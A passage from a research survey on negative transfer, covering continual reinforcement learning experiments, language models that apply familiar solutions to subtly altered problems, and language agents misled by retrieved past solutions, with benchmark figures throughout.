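In longer sequences, the agent had several old policies to explore with. Wołczyk and colleagues tested four ways to explore in a sequence that ran through the ten tasks twice. With EWC, which protects weights that mattered for earlier tasks, forward transfer was −0.14 whether the agent explored with random actions or with its most recent policy. It rose to 0.21 when the agent picked old policies at random and to 0.28 when it tried them all and used the one with the highest return. With PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task, the way the agent explored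 made little difference.

ClonEx combines this best-return exploration with rehearsal of old behaviour. It reached a final success rate of 87%, compared with 80% for PackNet, and raised forward transfer from 0.18 to 0.54. An agent that always got the full benefit of the best single earlier task would have scored about 0.55. *Continual Knowledge Adaptation* (2025) reported an 8.02% improvement in forward transfer over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

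One harmed pair in 100 is hard to reconcile with the heavy losses in Ahn and colleagues' experiments, but the two groups measured different things. Wołczyk and colleagues used a score that increases with faster learning, while Ahn and colleagues compared success at the end of training and selected tasks with little room for improvement. The networks and training times also differed. Still, ClonEx did very well on one set of Meta-World tasks and lost half its success on another, so a good average on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict performance on another.

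### How a wrong start affects the data

A network that learns from labelled examples receives the right answers even if it starts with bad weights, but a reinforcement learner has to find good actions itself. Its current policy determines which actions it tries, so if the policy keeps leading it to the wrong place, most of its new data will come from there.

Suppose an agent earns a reward only if it chooses correctly at five forks in a row. An untrained agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 32 attempts. An agent whose old policy takes the wrong branch 90% of the time at every fork succeeds about once in 100,000. If only the last fork has changed, so that the old policy is right 90% of the time at the first four forks and 10% of the time at the last, the agent succeeds about once in 15 attempts (0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.066). An old policy that is usually wrong at the last fork can therefore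 still find the reward sooner than random search.

If each correct turn earned a reward, a wrong turn at the first fork would immediately go unrewarded. When the only reward comes at the end, an agent that goes wrong at the first fork and one that goes wrong at the fifth both earn 0. An algorithm that only reinforces rewarded actions doesn't change the policy after either failure. A critic that still predicts the old reward can learn from its absence, but the correction has to pass back from the end of the path to the fork where the agent went wrong.

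Continual World probably understates this problem, because it gives frequent rewards for progress during training and uses success or failure only for evaluation. Best-return exploration also relies on those frequent rewards. If every old policy earns zero on the new task, the agent has no basis for choosing among them.

### Similarity and forgetting

Researchers studying forgetting have examined the effect of task similarity more directly. As Graham recounts, a 2013 study of neural networks found no consistent pattern, but in 2020 Ramasesh and colleagues found that image classifiers forgot an old task most when the new one was moderately similar to it. One might have expected less forgetting the more similar the tasks were.

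Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, reproduced this result in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each task is a "teacher", a small network that labels random inputs. A "student" network learns to match the first teacher and then switches to the second. In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden neuron and the student has two, enough to learn both tasks. Similarity is the cosine between the teachers' input weights, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. Forgetting after t steps on the second task is

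F(t) = error on task 1 after t steps − error on task 1 at the switch

Forgetting was greatest when the tasks were moderately similar. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can assign a neuron to each task if the tasks are unrelated, and has nothing to separate if they are identical. Moderately similar tasks overlap enough to be hard to separate but still need different answers.

In the same experiment, reuse also harmed learning on the new task. Just after the switch, students learned faster the more the two teachers had in common. Progress then stalled, and only students whose two tasks were nearly unrelated recovered. The others remained stuck, although a student with random starting weights would have learned the second task without difficulty. A brief test after the switch would therefore have made reuse look helpful in exactly the cases where it later caused harm.

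Lee and colleagues also distinguish the features that a network extracts from the readout, which is how the network uses them. Telling odd digits from even ones needs much the same features as telling digits up to 4 from larger ones, but a different readout. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but can share a readout. In simulations of wider networks, when one kind of similarity was held fixed, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of the other. The eleventh corridor has the same features as the first ten but needs a different readout.

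Later work suggests that forgetting does not always peak at intermediate similarity. In the analytical model of *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), high similarity consistently reduced forgetting, and an intermediate peak appeared only when the model had far more parameters than it needed. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting increased as the tasks shared fewer classes. Similarity alone had no significant effect in Graham's reinforcement learning agents. These papers define similarity differently and mostly measure how new learning harms performance on old tasks, so they do not show how often earlier learning harms performance on new ones.

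### A reversal in robot navigation

Reuse can help in one setup and hurt in another, even on the same task. Dong, Saint-Germain and daCunha (2026), in *When Experience Helps or Hinders*, simulated three robots that each had to reach a goal on an open field. Each robot had a strategy of five movement settings and four rules, and a controller that learned by trial and error. The strategy recommended actions, but the controller could override them. After each round, a language model used reports of the robots' attempts to revise their strategies.

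The researchers tested all eight combinations of three two-way choices. The language model received either reports from all three robots or only the robot's own. It revised either the robot's previous strategy or a default one. The controller either kept what it had learned between rounds or started again. Performance was the average number of time steps needed to reach the goal, with failures counted as 1,000.

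Keeping the controller's learning improved average final performance in every combination. The effect of reusing the previous strategy depended on the other two settings:

| | Own reports only | Reports from all robots |
|---|---|---|
| Controller starts again each round | Reuse helped | Reuse helped |
| Controller keeps its learning | Reuse helped | Reuse hurt |

Dong and colleagues suggest that a revised strategy can disrupt a controller that has learned to work with the old one. They tested identical revisions on controllers with 250 and 2,500 steps of practice. A third of the way through training, the revisions at first helped the less practised controllers on average and hurt the more practised ones, although these still performed better overall. The less practised controllers improved with further training under the new strategy, but identical copies that kept the old strategy improved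 more, so the improvement came from practice rather than the revision.

Late in training, the language model produced better revisions when it started from the default and consulted the previous strategy than when it edited the previous strategy directly.

The study had three runs, too few to show that the reversal would recur given how much results varied. The reversal is a difference in averages, and individual runs varied. One comparison system, with a fixed strategy chosen in advance, averaged 13.8 and 20.9 steps in two runs but 116.5 in the third. Each final test had 90 trials, so a single failure added about 11 steps to a run's average. Each run also used a different random seed, set of motion conditions and assignment of language models to robots, so the effects of these differences cannot be separated.

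### How much of the harm comes from false analogy?

Negative transfer is an outcome, and a false analogy is only one of its possible causes. Each cause should leave a different pattern:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of plasticity | The network learns poorly in general | Most new tasks suffer, but a fresh network learns them |
| Conflicting gradients | Updates that help one task hurt another | Harm appears when the agent trains on both tasks at once |
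| Plain dissimilarity | Old knowledge is of little use | Harm grows as the tasks become less alike |
| False analogy | Visible likeness triggers the wrong action | Harm shrinks when only the old task's appearance is changed |

Researchers do not always separate these causes. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* treats negative transfer as a factor in loss of plasticity, but Ahn and colleagues treat them as distinct problems. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues link loss of plasticity to churn, the changes in a network's outputs caused by each batch of training data. Churn can grow whether or not the tasks look alike.

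Some of the harm cannot come from false analogy, because it also occurs when the old and new tasks are the same. When Wołczyk and colleagues allowed only the critic's output layer to learn, earlier learning harmed performance on all 100 pairs of tasks, including the ten in which the two tasks were identical.

When a task suffers after almost any earlier task, that is also evidence against false analogy, which depends on a particular pair of tasks. In *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), three tasks in one sequence did worse after almost any other task. The paper's explanation is that the agent begins each task with an empty replay buffer and a new output layer, so it first learns from nearly random actions. In Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments, too, transfer depended more on the new task than on the old one.

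Ahn and colleagues' results vary with the earlier task. Conflicting gradients are an unlikely explanation, because fine-tuning used only the new task's data. Ahn and colleagues attribute the harm to dissimilarity, but they never measured how similar the tasks were, and they note that tasks with the same first word in their names can be very different. Sweep-into and push-wall both involve moving a puck across a table, so a misleading similarity is possible for that pair. But the agents reused their latest weights for every new task, without judging whether it was like the earlier one.

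The order in which an agent learns the same tasks can matter. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four kinds of parking. Perpendicular parking seemed to help with shallow diagonal parking, but starting with parallel parking may have made the later tasks harder to learn. Two tasks are equally similar in either order, so similarity can't explain such a difference by itself.

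A few experiments come closer to isolating the effect of misleading similarity. In Fernández and Veloso's experiments, the office looked the same for every task and only the goal moved, so the robot's losses came from following old routes in a familiar place. But the robot had to reuse those routes, so the experiments show the harm from a bad match but not why an agent would choose one. Lee and colleagues varied similarity while keeping the student and its training the same, so the similarity itself caused learning to stall. However, they varied the overlap between the teachers' internal weights, not the teachers' outward appearance.

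Kessler, Parker-Holder and Ball (2021), in *Same State, Different Task*, study agents that must pursue different goals from the same observation, as in the corridors. They focus mainly on how to retain both behaviours. *SPIRE* (2026) traces how each old skill affects learning on a new task. Two compatible skills contributed to faster learning and an incompatible one did not, but this does not necessarily mean that the incompatible skill misled the agent.

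None of these reinforcement-learning experiments varied a task's appearance and its correct action independently. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the clearest example of a false analogy, in which a language agent played a game with mirrored controls. The action that brought two markers together on one level had the opposite effect on the next. In all three runs with the model Opus 5, the agent carried the old direction over to the new level and then had to correct its scripts. In two of those runs, it replaced the fixed direction with a setting that it had to supply whenever it ran the script.

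## Do language models treat altered problems as familiar ones?

In tests from 2025, leading language models often gave the standard solution to a familiar problem even after researchers had changed a condition so that this solution was wrong. The best models of late 2026 seldom fail on easy questions, but this kind of mistake still occurs.

Altered problems provide a control that the reinforcement-learning experiments lacked. A researcher creates a near-miss pair by changing one decisive condition in a well-known problem while keeping nearly all of its wording. The source task is a type of problem the model was trained on, and the target task is the altered version. If the model solves the original but uses the same method on the altered version, it has the skill to solve the first but wrongly treats that skill as applicable to the second.

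### The drifting boat

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, give a simple example. A boat travels at 15 km/h in still water, and the current flows at 3 km/h. The boat takes 8 hours to travel downstream from A to B. How long does the return trip take? The standard solution adds the current on the way down and subtracts it on the way back:

distance = (15 + 3) × 8 = 144 km

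return time = 144 / (15 − 3) = 12 hours

In the altered version, the boat drifts from A to B. A drifting boat moves only as fast as the current, so it covers 3 × 8 = 24 km, and the return trip takes 24 / 12 = 2 hours. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, again multiplied 18 by 8 and answered 12 hours. Its only mistake was adding the boat's own speed to the current in the first step. The model also failed when the question used "floating" instead of "drifting", but it accounted for the change when the question used both words.

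Yan and colleagues built a Chinese benchmark of 158 text pairs and 57 image pairs. Their annotators collected puzzles that leading models could solve, then changed as few words as possible to make each puzzle need a different method. Across 23 models, the average score on the text problems fell by 52 points after the change. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%, and o1 from 86% to 30%. The models did worst on 32 text problems that had no solution after the change, such as one about which way the smoke from an electric train blows. No model got more than 14% of these right.

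### Misleading problems and harder problems

A model might fail on an altered problem because the new version is harder, rather than because the model treats it as the familiar one. To help separate these causes, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, wrote two new versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. One version had a harmless edit, such as a different number, and the original method still worked. The other had a hard edit, which was also small but meant that the original method no longer worked. Both kinds of edit changed the answer.

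| Model | Original | Harmless edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |

All 18 models scored lower on the hard edits than on the originals. These drops overstate the effect of false analogy, because the hard edits often required more advanced mathematics. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 errors from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors (eight) and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (five) to memorised methods. These percentages are rough because the samples are small.

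In one of these problems, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a set order, and the task is to find the chance that each presenter after the first sits next to the previous one. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but now the person in the middle must also go second. That is true in a third of the consecutive arrangements, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In some of the other attempts, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

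*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of added difficulty by changing puzzles in ways that make them trivial. In one well-known puzzle, a hotel with infinitely many rooms is full, and every guest has to move to make room for one more. In the altered version, a car arrives at an infinite garage that is only partly full, so the attendant can point the driver to an empty space.

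Jang and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. On 80 puzzles, Qwen3-32B was right 68% of the time without extended reasoning and 37% with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 73% to 53%. In one case, a reasoning model reinterpreted a pair of "permanently infertile" rabbits as temporarily infertile, then calculated the usual Fibonacci sequence. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% with or without extended reasoning, and QwQ-32B did better than the ordinary model it was paired with (38% against 30%). The 80 puzzles also come from only ten basic ideas, so they are less varied than 80 unrelated puzzles would be.

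The same benchmark includes 84 altered mathematics problems, but at least two of the six that Jang and colleagues print as examples have wrong official answers. One answer includes x = −1 as a solution to an equation whose denominator is zero at that value. The other problem uses each digit from 1 to 9 once in the fraction (a × b × c − d × e × f)/(g × h × i), where a to f are six consecutive digits in any order. The official minimum is 1/36, but (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4)/(7 × 8 × 9) equals 1/84. A model that solved either problem correctly would have been marked wrong. The puzzle results are more trustworthy because the puzzles' answers are easy to check.

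### Careless reading, typing errors and memorised answers

Careless reading probably causes some of these failures, but it can't easily explain why models fail more often on hard edits than on harmless ones. A model has to notice the changed number to solve a problem with a harmless edit, and o1-mini solved about 95% of those problems.

Jang and colleagues also used a language model to check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the conditions of the problem. With extended reasoning, 96% of Qwen3-32B's puzzle responses passed this check, but only 38% of those that passed reached the right answer. The check is lenient, since a response passes if any part of its early reasoning resembles a step in the official solution. Even so, the result suggests the model often considered the right idea and then abandoned it.

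A failure is easier to excuse when the altered question looks like it contains a typing error. Another of Yan and colleagues' problems asks when two cars will meet if they set off in opposite directions from different cities. The person asking may well have meant that the cars drive towards each other, in which case the standard answer is the useful one. Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the models that every question was correct and should be taken literally. Scores on the altered problems rose by about 5 points on average, and o1's rose from 30% to 41%. Assumed typing errors therefore explain some of the failures, but most remained.

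The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the unaltered problems from 82% to 44%. In one response, the model declined to judge whether a game was fair because the question had not defined fairness. Jang and colleagues tried similar hints with Qwen3-32B on altered problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Its score rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the hint. It scored 73% on the original problems.

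Models' errors on altered problems are better explained by half-remembered methods than by memorised answers. If models had simply memorised answers, they would tend to repeat the original answer after a hard edit, but Huang and colleagues found that such repeats made up less than 10% of errors for 15 of the 18 models. The models also hardly ever reproduced their response to the original problem word for word. In the boat problem, o1 recalculated the distance using a formula that no longer applied.

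### Medical questions

Doctors can fixate on a familiar pattern, much as Luchins's volunteers did with their water jars. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. For example, a patient on a blood thinner might seem likely to have a brain bleed, but the question states that the patient has no brain. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information.

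The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, while five physicians averaged 66%. The leading models were also overconfident, in that they often gave the same wrong answer on every run.

mARC-QA is weaker evidence of false analogy than the paired problems because it has no unaltered versions of its questions, so a model could fail for lack of medical knowledge. In one answer, o1 falsely asserted that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead. The questions were also hard for people. There were 20 that most of the physicians got wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of those and consistently wrong on eight.

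*MedEinst* (2026) examines how GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B misdiagnose cases that resemble one condition but include decisive evidence against it. In some failures, the model never mentioned that evidence, which is consistent with careless reading. In others, advanced models such as GPT-5 identified the contradiction but made up a medical mechanism to reconcile it with the wrong diagnosis.

### Misleading worked examples

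A model can also take an unsuitable solution from its prompt. People often give a model worked examples to show it how to approach a problem, and an agent that searches its own past work adds earlier solutions to its prompt in a similar way. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether good examples help reasoning models. For each question, they searched a collection of 114,000 worked problems and put the most similar ones in the prompt.

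Accuracy fell for all five models, and fell further with more examples. On the 2025 AIME, one example lowered scores by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered them by as much as 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the losses were 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the harm to overlapping wording, which leads a model to copy steps from the example. In one case, the example used the digits 1 to 8 to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each summed to around 18. The new problem used the same digits but concerned divisibility by 22. The model copied the split and concluded that the digits in odd and even positions each add up to 18.

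This case is less clear than it looks, because the copied conclusion is true if the number uses each digit once. For a number to be divisible by 11, the two sums of its alternating digits must differ by a multiple of 11. The eight digits add up to 36, and the only split that works is 18 and 18. The model's mistake was taking the conclusion from the example instead of deriving it from the divisibility rule.

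A second case is a clearer false analogy. The example barred certain people from sitting next to each other. In the new problem, no occupied chair could have an occupied chair on both sides, which rules out three in a row but allows two. The model did not allow any two people to sit next to each other, as in the example, and so solved a stricter problem.

The researchers' remedy, Insight-to-Solve, puts a comparison between the example and the answer:

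1. The model lists the similarities and differences between the example's question and the new one.
2. It uses this comparison and the worked solution to decide which methods carry over.
3. It solves the new problem with that analysis in view but without the worked solution.

In an optional further stage, the model looks for errors in its reasoning and revises it. Insight-to-Solve raised GPT-4.1's score on the 2025 AIME from 34% with no examples to 48%, and o1-mini gained 2.7 points. The extra steps take more computation, which might account for some of the gain, but the method also beat other ways of using extra computation. A simpler fix was to remove the example just before the model wrote its final answer. This worked better than leaving the example in place but worse than giving no example.

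Worked examples sometimes help. When Yan and colleagues showed nine leading models the original puzzle and its solution, scores on the altered version rose by about 5 points on average. Huang and colleagues found larger effects in both directions. When shown the original solution, the large commercial models corrected 24% to 40% of their earlier errors on the hard edits, but they also made new errors on problems they had previously solved. For most models, the net gain was below 5 points.

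### GPT-4 and people on business analogies

In the experiments above, researchers chose the misleading problem or example. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) instead let GPT-4 and people choose between two stories as analogies for business problems. There were two problems, and each story was a good guide to only one of them. One story was the tumour puzzle from Gick and Holyoak's studies, in which several weak rays converge on a target. The other was about survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived.

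The researchers compared 199 people with 60 runs of GPT-4. GPT-4 solved more of the problems but was worse at matching them to the right story. It almost never missed a relevant story (high recall), but it often applied an irrelevant one as well (low precision). People seldom used the wrong story but often failed to recognise the right one. GPT-4's errors came mostly from surface features, while people's more often came from misunderstanding the causal pattern in a story.

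The researchers identified the matches by asking each person or model which story they had used, and GPT-4's reply may not reflect how it reached its solution. GPT-4 also dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, so they may not share its preference for surface features.

### Results for the models of 2026

Newer models have replaced the ones in the 2025 tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four. Each family has a new question and three variants that change the names, wording or layout but not the underlying task, so comparisons within a family mainly test the effect of harmless edits. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

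Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would be right every time if it answered all four questions in a family four times each, which makes 16 answers:

| Model | Single answer correct | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
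| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Sixteen correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 97.8% chance of getting each answer right would meet it only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra met it more often because its errors were concentrated in a few questions.

Most of the inconsistency has little to do with false analogy, since errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture, made up 73% of wrong answers. On families without images, the nine best models met the 16-answer standard 83% to 97% of the time. A model that failed on one question was only slightly more likely to fail on the others in the same family, but different models often failed on the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Small details can therefore matter a great deal,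 but these shared failures don't show whether a detail was hard to see or made the question look misleadingly familiar.

The most direct evidence of false analogy is that the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise in about 8% of wrong answers, or roughly 1 in 130 of all answers. The failure rate on altered puzzles alone would be higher, because the benchmark also includes many questions on counting, colours and other subjects that have no familiar version. The 8% is approximate, since a language model classified the errors and the category combines two kinds of mistake.

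Extended reasoning also looks more useful than it did in 2025. Gemini 4 Carbon met the 16-answer standard on 97.5% of mathematical and rule-following families at high reasoning effort, but only 55.1% at low effort. These questions differ from Jang and colleagues' puzzles, so long reasoning may still lead models back to a familiar solution on altered problems. Humanity's First Exam also tests only single answers without tools. In a longer task, a model can build later steps on a wrong assumption, as Opus 5 did when it wrote scripts for a game whose controls had been reversed.

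## What goes wrong when language agents retrieve past successes?

Language agents tend to follow the past solutions they retrieve, even when these contain errors, outdated commands or facts that were true only of the earlier task. In most comparisons, agents that reuse past solutions still perform better on average than agents that don't, so a benchmark's overall score can hide these failures.

### From one attempt to the next

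Many language agents keep an agent memory of their own past work. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe such a memory as a list of pairs (q, e), where q is a task and e is the record of what the agent did. Each new task goes through the same cycle:

1. The agent compares the new task with every stored q, often by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and retrieves the closest few pairs.
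2. The surrounding program puts those pairs into the language model's prompt as worked examples.
3. The model attempts the new task.
4. The program decides whether to store the new attempt and whether to delete any old ones.

The model's weights never change, so loss of plasticity cannot explain a bad result. A researcher can get a no-reuse baseline by leaving the memory out of the prompt. The cycle's first step compares only the tasks, so a pair can rank first even if its solution is wrong or does not fit the new task. The fourth step can turn one bad attempt into an example for many later attempts.

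### Closer matches, closer copies

Xiong and colleagues studied this cycle in three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records and retrieves four past attempts for each question. AgentDriver retrieves one past case to plan a car's path over the next three seconds. The third agent retrieves three past cases to identify attacks in network traffic.

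For each task, the researchers measured how similar the new task was to the retrieved one (input similarity) and how similar their solutions were (output similarity). For EHRAgent, input similarity was the highest cosine similarity between the new question and any retrieved question. They measured output similarity with a program that detects plagiarised code.

Output similarity rose with input similarity in all three agents, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call experience following. It also appeared when they ran AgentDriver with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. If the pattern reflects copying, agents copy most closely when two tasks look most alike, which makes tasks that only look similar especially dangerous. The pattern appeared even though none of these agents was rewarded for reuse.

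These curves don't prove that the agents copy. They plot running averages over a long sequence of tasks, and both averages could rise because a growing memory contains closer matches. Similar tasks also tend to have similar correct solutions, so two outputs can be alike even if the agent ignored the example. For AgentDriver, the paper's appendix defines output similarity as how close the planned path is to the correct one, which would measure accuracy rather than copying.

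Firmer evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers let AgentDriver retrieve the same cases but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. Its performance improved immediately. Only the stored solutions had changed, so errors in them must have affected the agent's driving. In another test, the researchers added random noise to the paths in AgentDriver's starting memory. Success fell rapidly within the first 500 tasks, although the agent stored nothing new.

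What the agent stores therefore matters a great deal. Xiong and colleagues gave each agent a starting memory of 100 or 180 records and compared four rules for adding to it:

| What the agent stored | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
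| Attempts that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

When AgentDriver stored every attempt, its memory grew to more than 2,000 records and its success rate fell by 8 percentage points. The agent used bad paths as examples in similar situations, then stored the bad paths that resulted. Storing only the attempts that a language model approved helped EHRAgent but left AgentDriver worse off than storing nothing. The strict check worked best, but it stands in for a human reviewer and needs the right answer for comparison, which a deployed agent seldom has. Every version in the table had a memory, so the results compare good records with bad ones and do not measure negative transfer.

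A wrong record can do harm even when the two tasks match in every respect that matters. A correct record that misleads is closer to a false analogy. Xiong and colleagues found signs of such records when they deleted any that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor average results. Every added record had already passed the strict check, yet the deletions raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. In the version published in 2026, they conclude that some past attempts that look correct are of little use as examples, or even misleading.

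The deleted records had high input similarity but low output similarity, so the agent had not copied them closely. The researchers attribute this to the records giving little guidance, which left the agent to its own reasoning. If an agent followed a false analogy, both similarities would be high and the answer would be wrong. In the clearest example, *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent with a memory scored −100 on a family of science tasks that an agent without one solved, because procedures for opposite goals, such as heating and cooling, looked alike.

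### Past solutions with outdated commands

A library of successes can harm an agent even if every solution in it was right at the time. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 134 tasks from the household game ALFWorld and a memory of 252 successful trajectories. For each task, the agent retrieved the ten most similar trajectories and saw them in full. Qwen2.5-14B completed 72.4% of the tasks without this memory and only 20.1% with it. The completion rate of the larger Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.3% to 69.4%.

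The stored trajectories used an older format for some commands. Suppose the old game accepted "put mug in cupboard" but the new one accepts only "move mug to cupboard". An agent that copied the old trajectory would carry the mug to the right place, then fail at the last step. Li and colleagues wrote fixed rules to convert the old commands to the current format. The rules changed only 19 of 877 lines, but the smaller model's success rate rose to 82.1%.

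To find out why the memory had done so much damage, the researchers kept the retrieved trajectories the same and varied how they presented them. Their full method, MATE (Memory Adaptation for Task-Conditioned Execution), converts the commands, removes old instructions and reduces each step to a short record of the situation, the action and its effect. Lengths are in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads:

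| What the agent saw | Average length | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved memory | – | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full trajectories | 15,401 | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Full trajectories, cut short | 2,004 | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full trajectories, commands converted | 15,342 | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| MATE | 1,617 | 81.3% | 93.3% |
| MATE without command conversion | 1,619 | 51.5% | – |
| Converted commands alone | 290 | 79.1% | 91.8% |

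Converting the commands gained the smaller model 62 points at almost the same length, whereas cutting the trajectories to about an eighth of their length gained it only 3, so length was not its main problem. The larger model gained about 11 points from the cut, so long prompts may have contributed to its difficulties. MATE's extra detail about situations and effects made no clear difference, since the converted commands did almost as well without it.

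The benefit that remained after the repair was modest. MATE beat the no-reuse baseline by 9 points with the smaller model and 6 with the larger one, and only the 6-point difference was statistically significant. With full converted trajectories, the larger model completed about one more task out of 134 than with no memory.

The problem also affected models other than Qwen. Full trajectories in the old format reduced gpt-5.4-mini's success rate from 78.4% to 59.7%. With the memory, the model failed 38 of the 105 tasks it had completed without it and completed 13 of the 29 it had failed, a net loss of 25 tasks.

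Fresh memories did no harm because their commands still worked. Qwen2.5-14B completed 79.9% of the ALFWorld tasks with newly collected trajectories and 72.4% without memory. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the current agent's own memories raised its score from 25.5% to 38.3%. MATE did slightly worse than full trajectories in both tests because it had no outdated commands to repair.

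The old plans in the study were still good, and the retrieved trajectories became useful once a program had translated a few commands. The search had therefore found relevant cases, but the available actions had changed, which comparing task descriptions cannot reveal. The study thus gives little evidence about how often similar tasks need different plans. The result resembles Novick and Holyoak's finding that students with a correct analogy could still fail to adapt the old procedure, except that here failing to adapt made the agent perform worse than it did with no example.

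### Memories from other kinds of coding task

A program can repair an outdated command automatically, but a memory whose advice does not suit the task is harder to repair. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories only from benchmarks other than the one being tested. The six benchmarks range from short programming puzzles to repairs of large codebases and machine-learning research.

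GPT-5-mini first attempted the tasks and turned its attempts, both successes and failures, into memories. The researchers compared four formats. A trajectory contains every command and its output, while a workflow keeps only a reusable series of commands. A summary explains in a paragraph what the agent did and why it worked or failed. An insight is a general lesson that leaves out file names and other details. For each new task, the agent retrieved three memories in one format. The scores count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

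| Memory format | All six benchmarks | Terminal-Bench 2 | ReplicationBench | MLGym-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 31.5% | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Trajectory | 53.4% | 27.0% | 12.2% | 58.3% |
| Workflow | 53.8% | 34.8% | 11.1% | 58.3% |
| Summary | 54.6% | 37.1% | 13.3% | 66.7% |
| Insight | 56.0% | 36.0% | 18.9% | 75.0% |

Insights raised the overall score on the three-attempt measure by 3.7 points, which works out to about 275 of 491 tasks solved, compared with 257 without memory. Seven of the 18 extra tasks came from ReplicationBench, which asks agents to reproduce results from astrophysics papers. On single attempts, the gain was only 1.9 points. Other models gained less over three attempts, with 2.6 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.8 for Qwen3-Coder.

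Trajectories helped slightly overall, but with them the agent solved about four fewer tasks on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work through a command line. The MLGym-Bench results are less informative than they look because the benchmark appears to have only 12 tasks. All its scores are multiples of a twelfth, so each change of 8.3 points is probably a single task.

To find out why insights helped, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the cases in which an insight turned a failure into a success. Only 5.5% of the benefit came from a specific algorithm or solution method. Most came from working habits, such as reading the existing code before editing it, making small changes and writing a quick test. These habits carry over to other tasks because they do not depend on the particular solution, just as the policy of trying one end of a corridor and then the other does not depend on where the exit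 is.

Kim and colleagues also examined tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it, and describe three kinds of negative transfer. They do not sort their worked examples into these kinds, but each example fits one of them:

- In domain-mismatched anchoring, a memory that looks relevant but has a different underlying structure points the agent in the wrong direction. One agent used the trajectory of a house-price prediction task as a guide to exploring a codebase, followed it too literally and ran into an error.
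- In false validation confidence, a memory about checking work makes the agent too sure of a superficial check. One agent had to improve a maze-solving program and train five versions of it. It retrieved advice to confirm that all the necessary files exist before an expensive run, and treated this as a reason to do only a short trial run.
- In misapplied best practice, the agent repeats a pattern that worked before without regard to what the new task requires. One agent had to complete a C++ project that converts a person's age into years on other planets. It retrieved a workflow for writing a new file in R, a different programming language, and overwrote the project's files without checking their structure.

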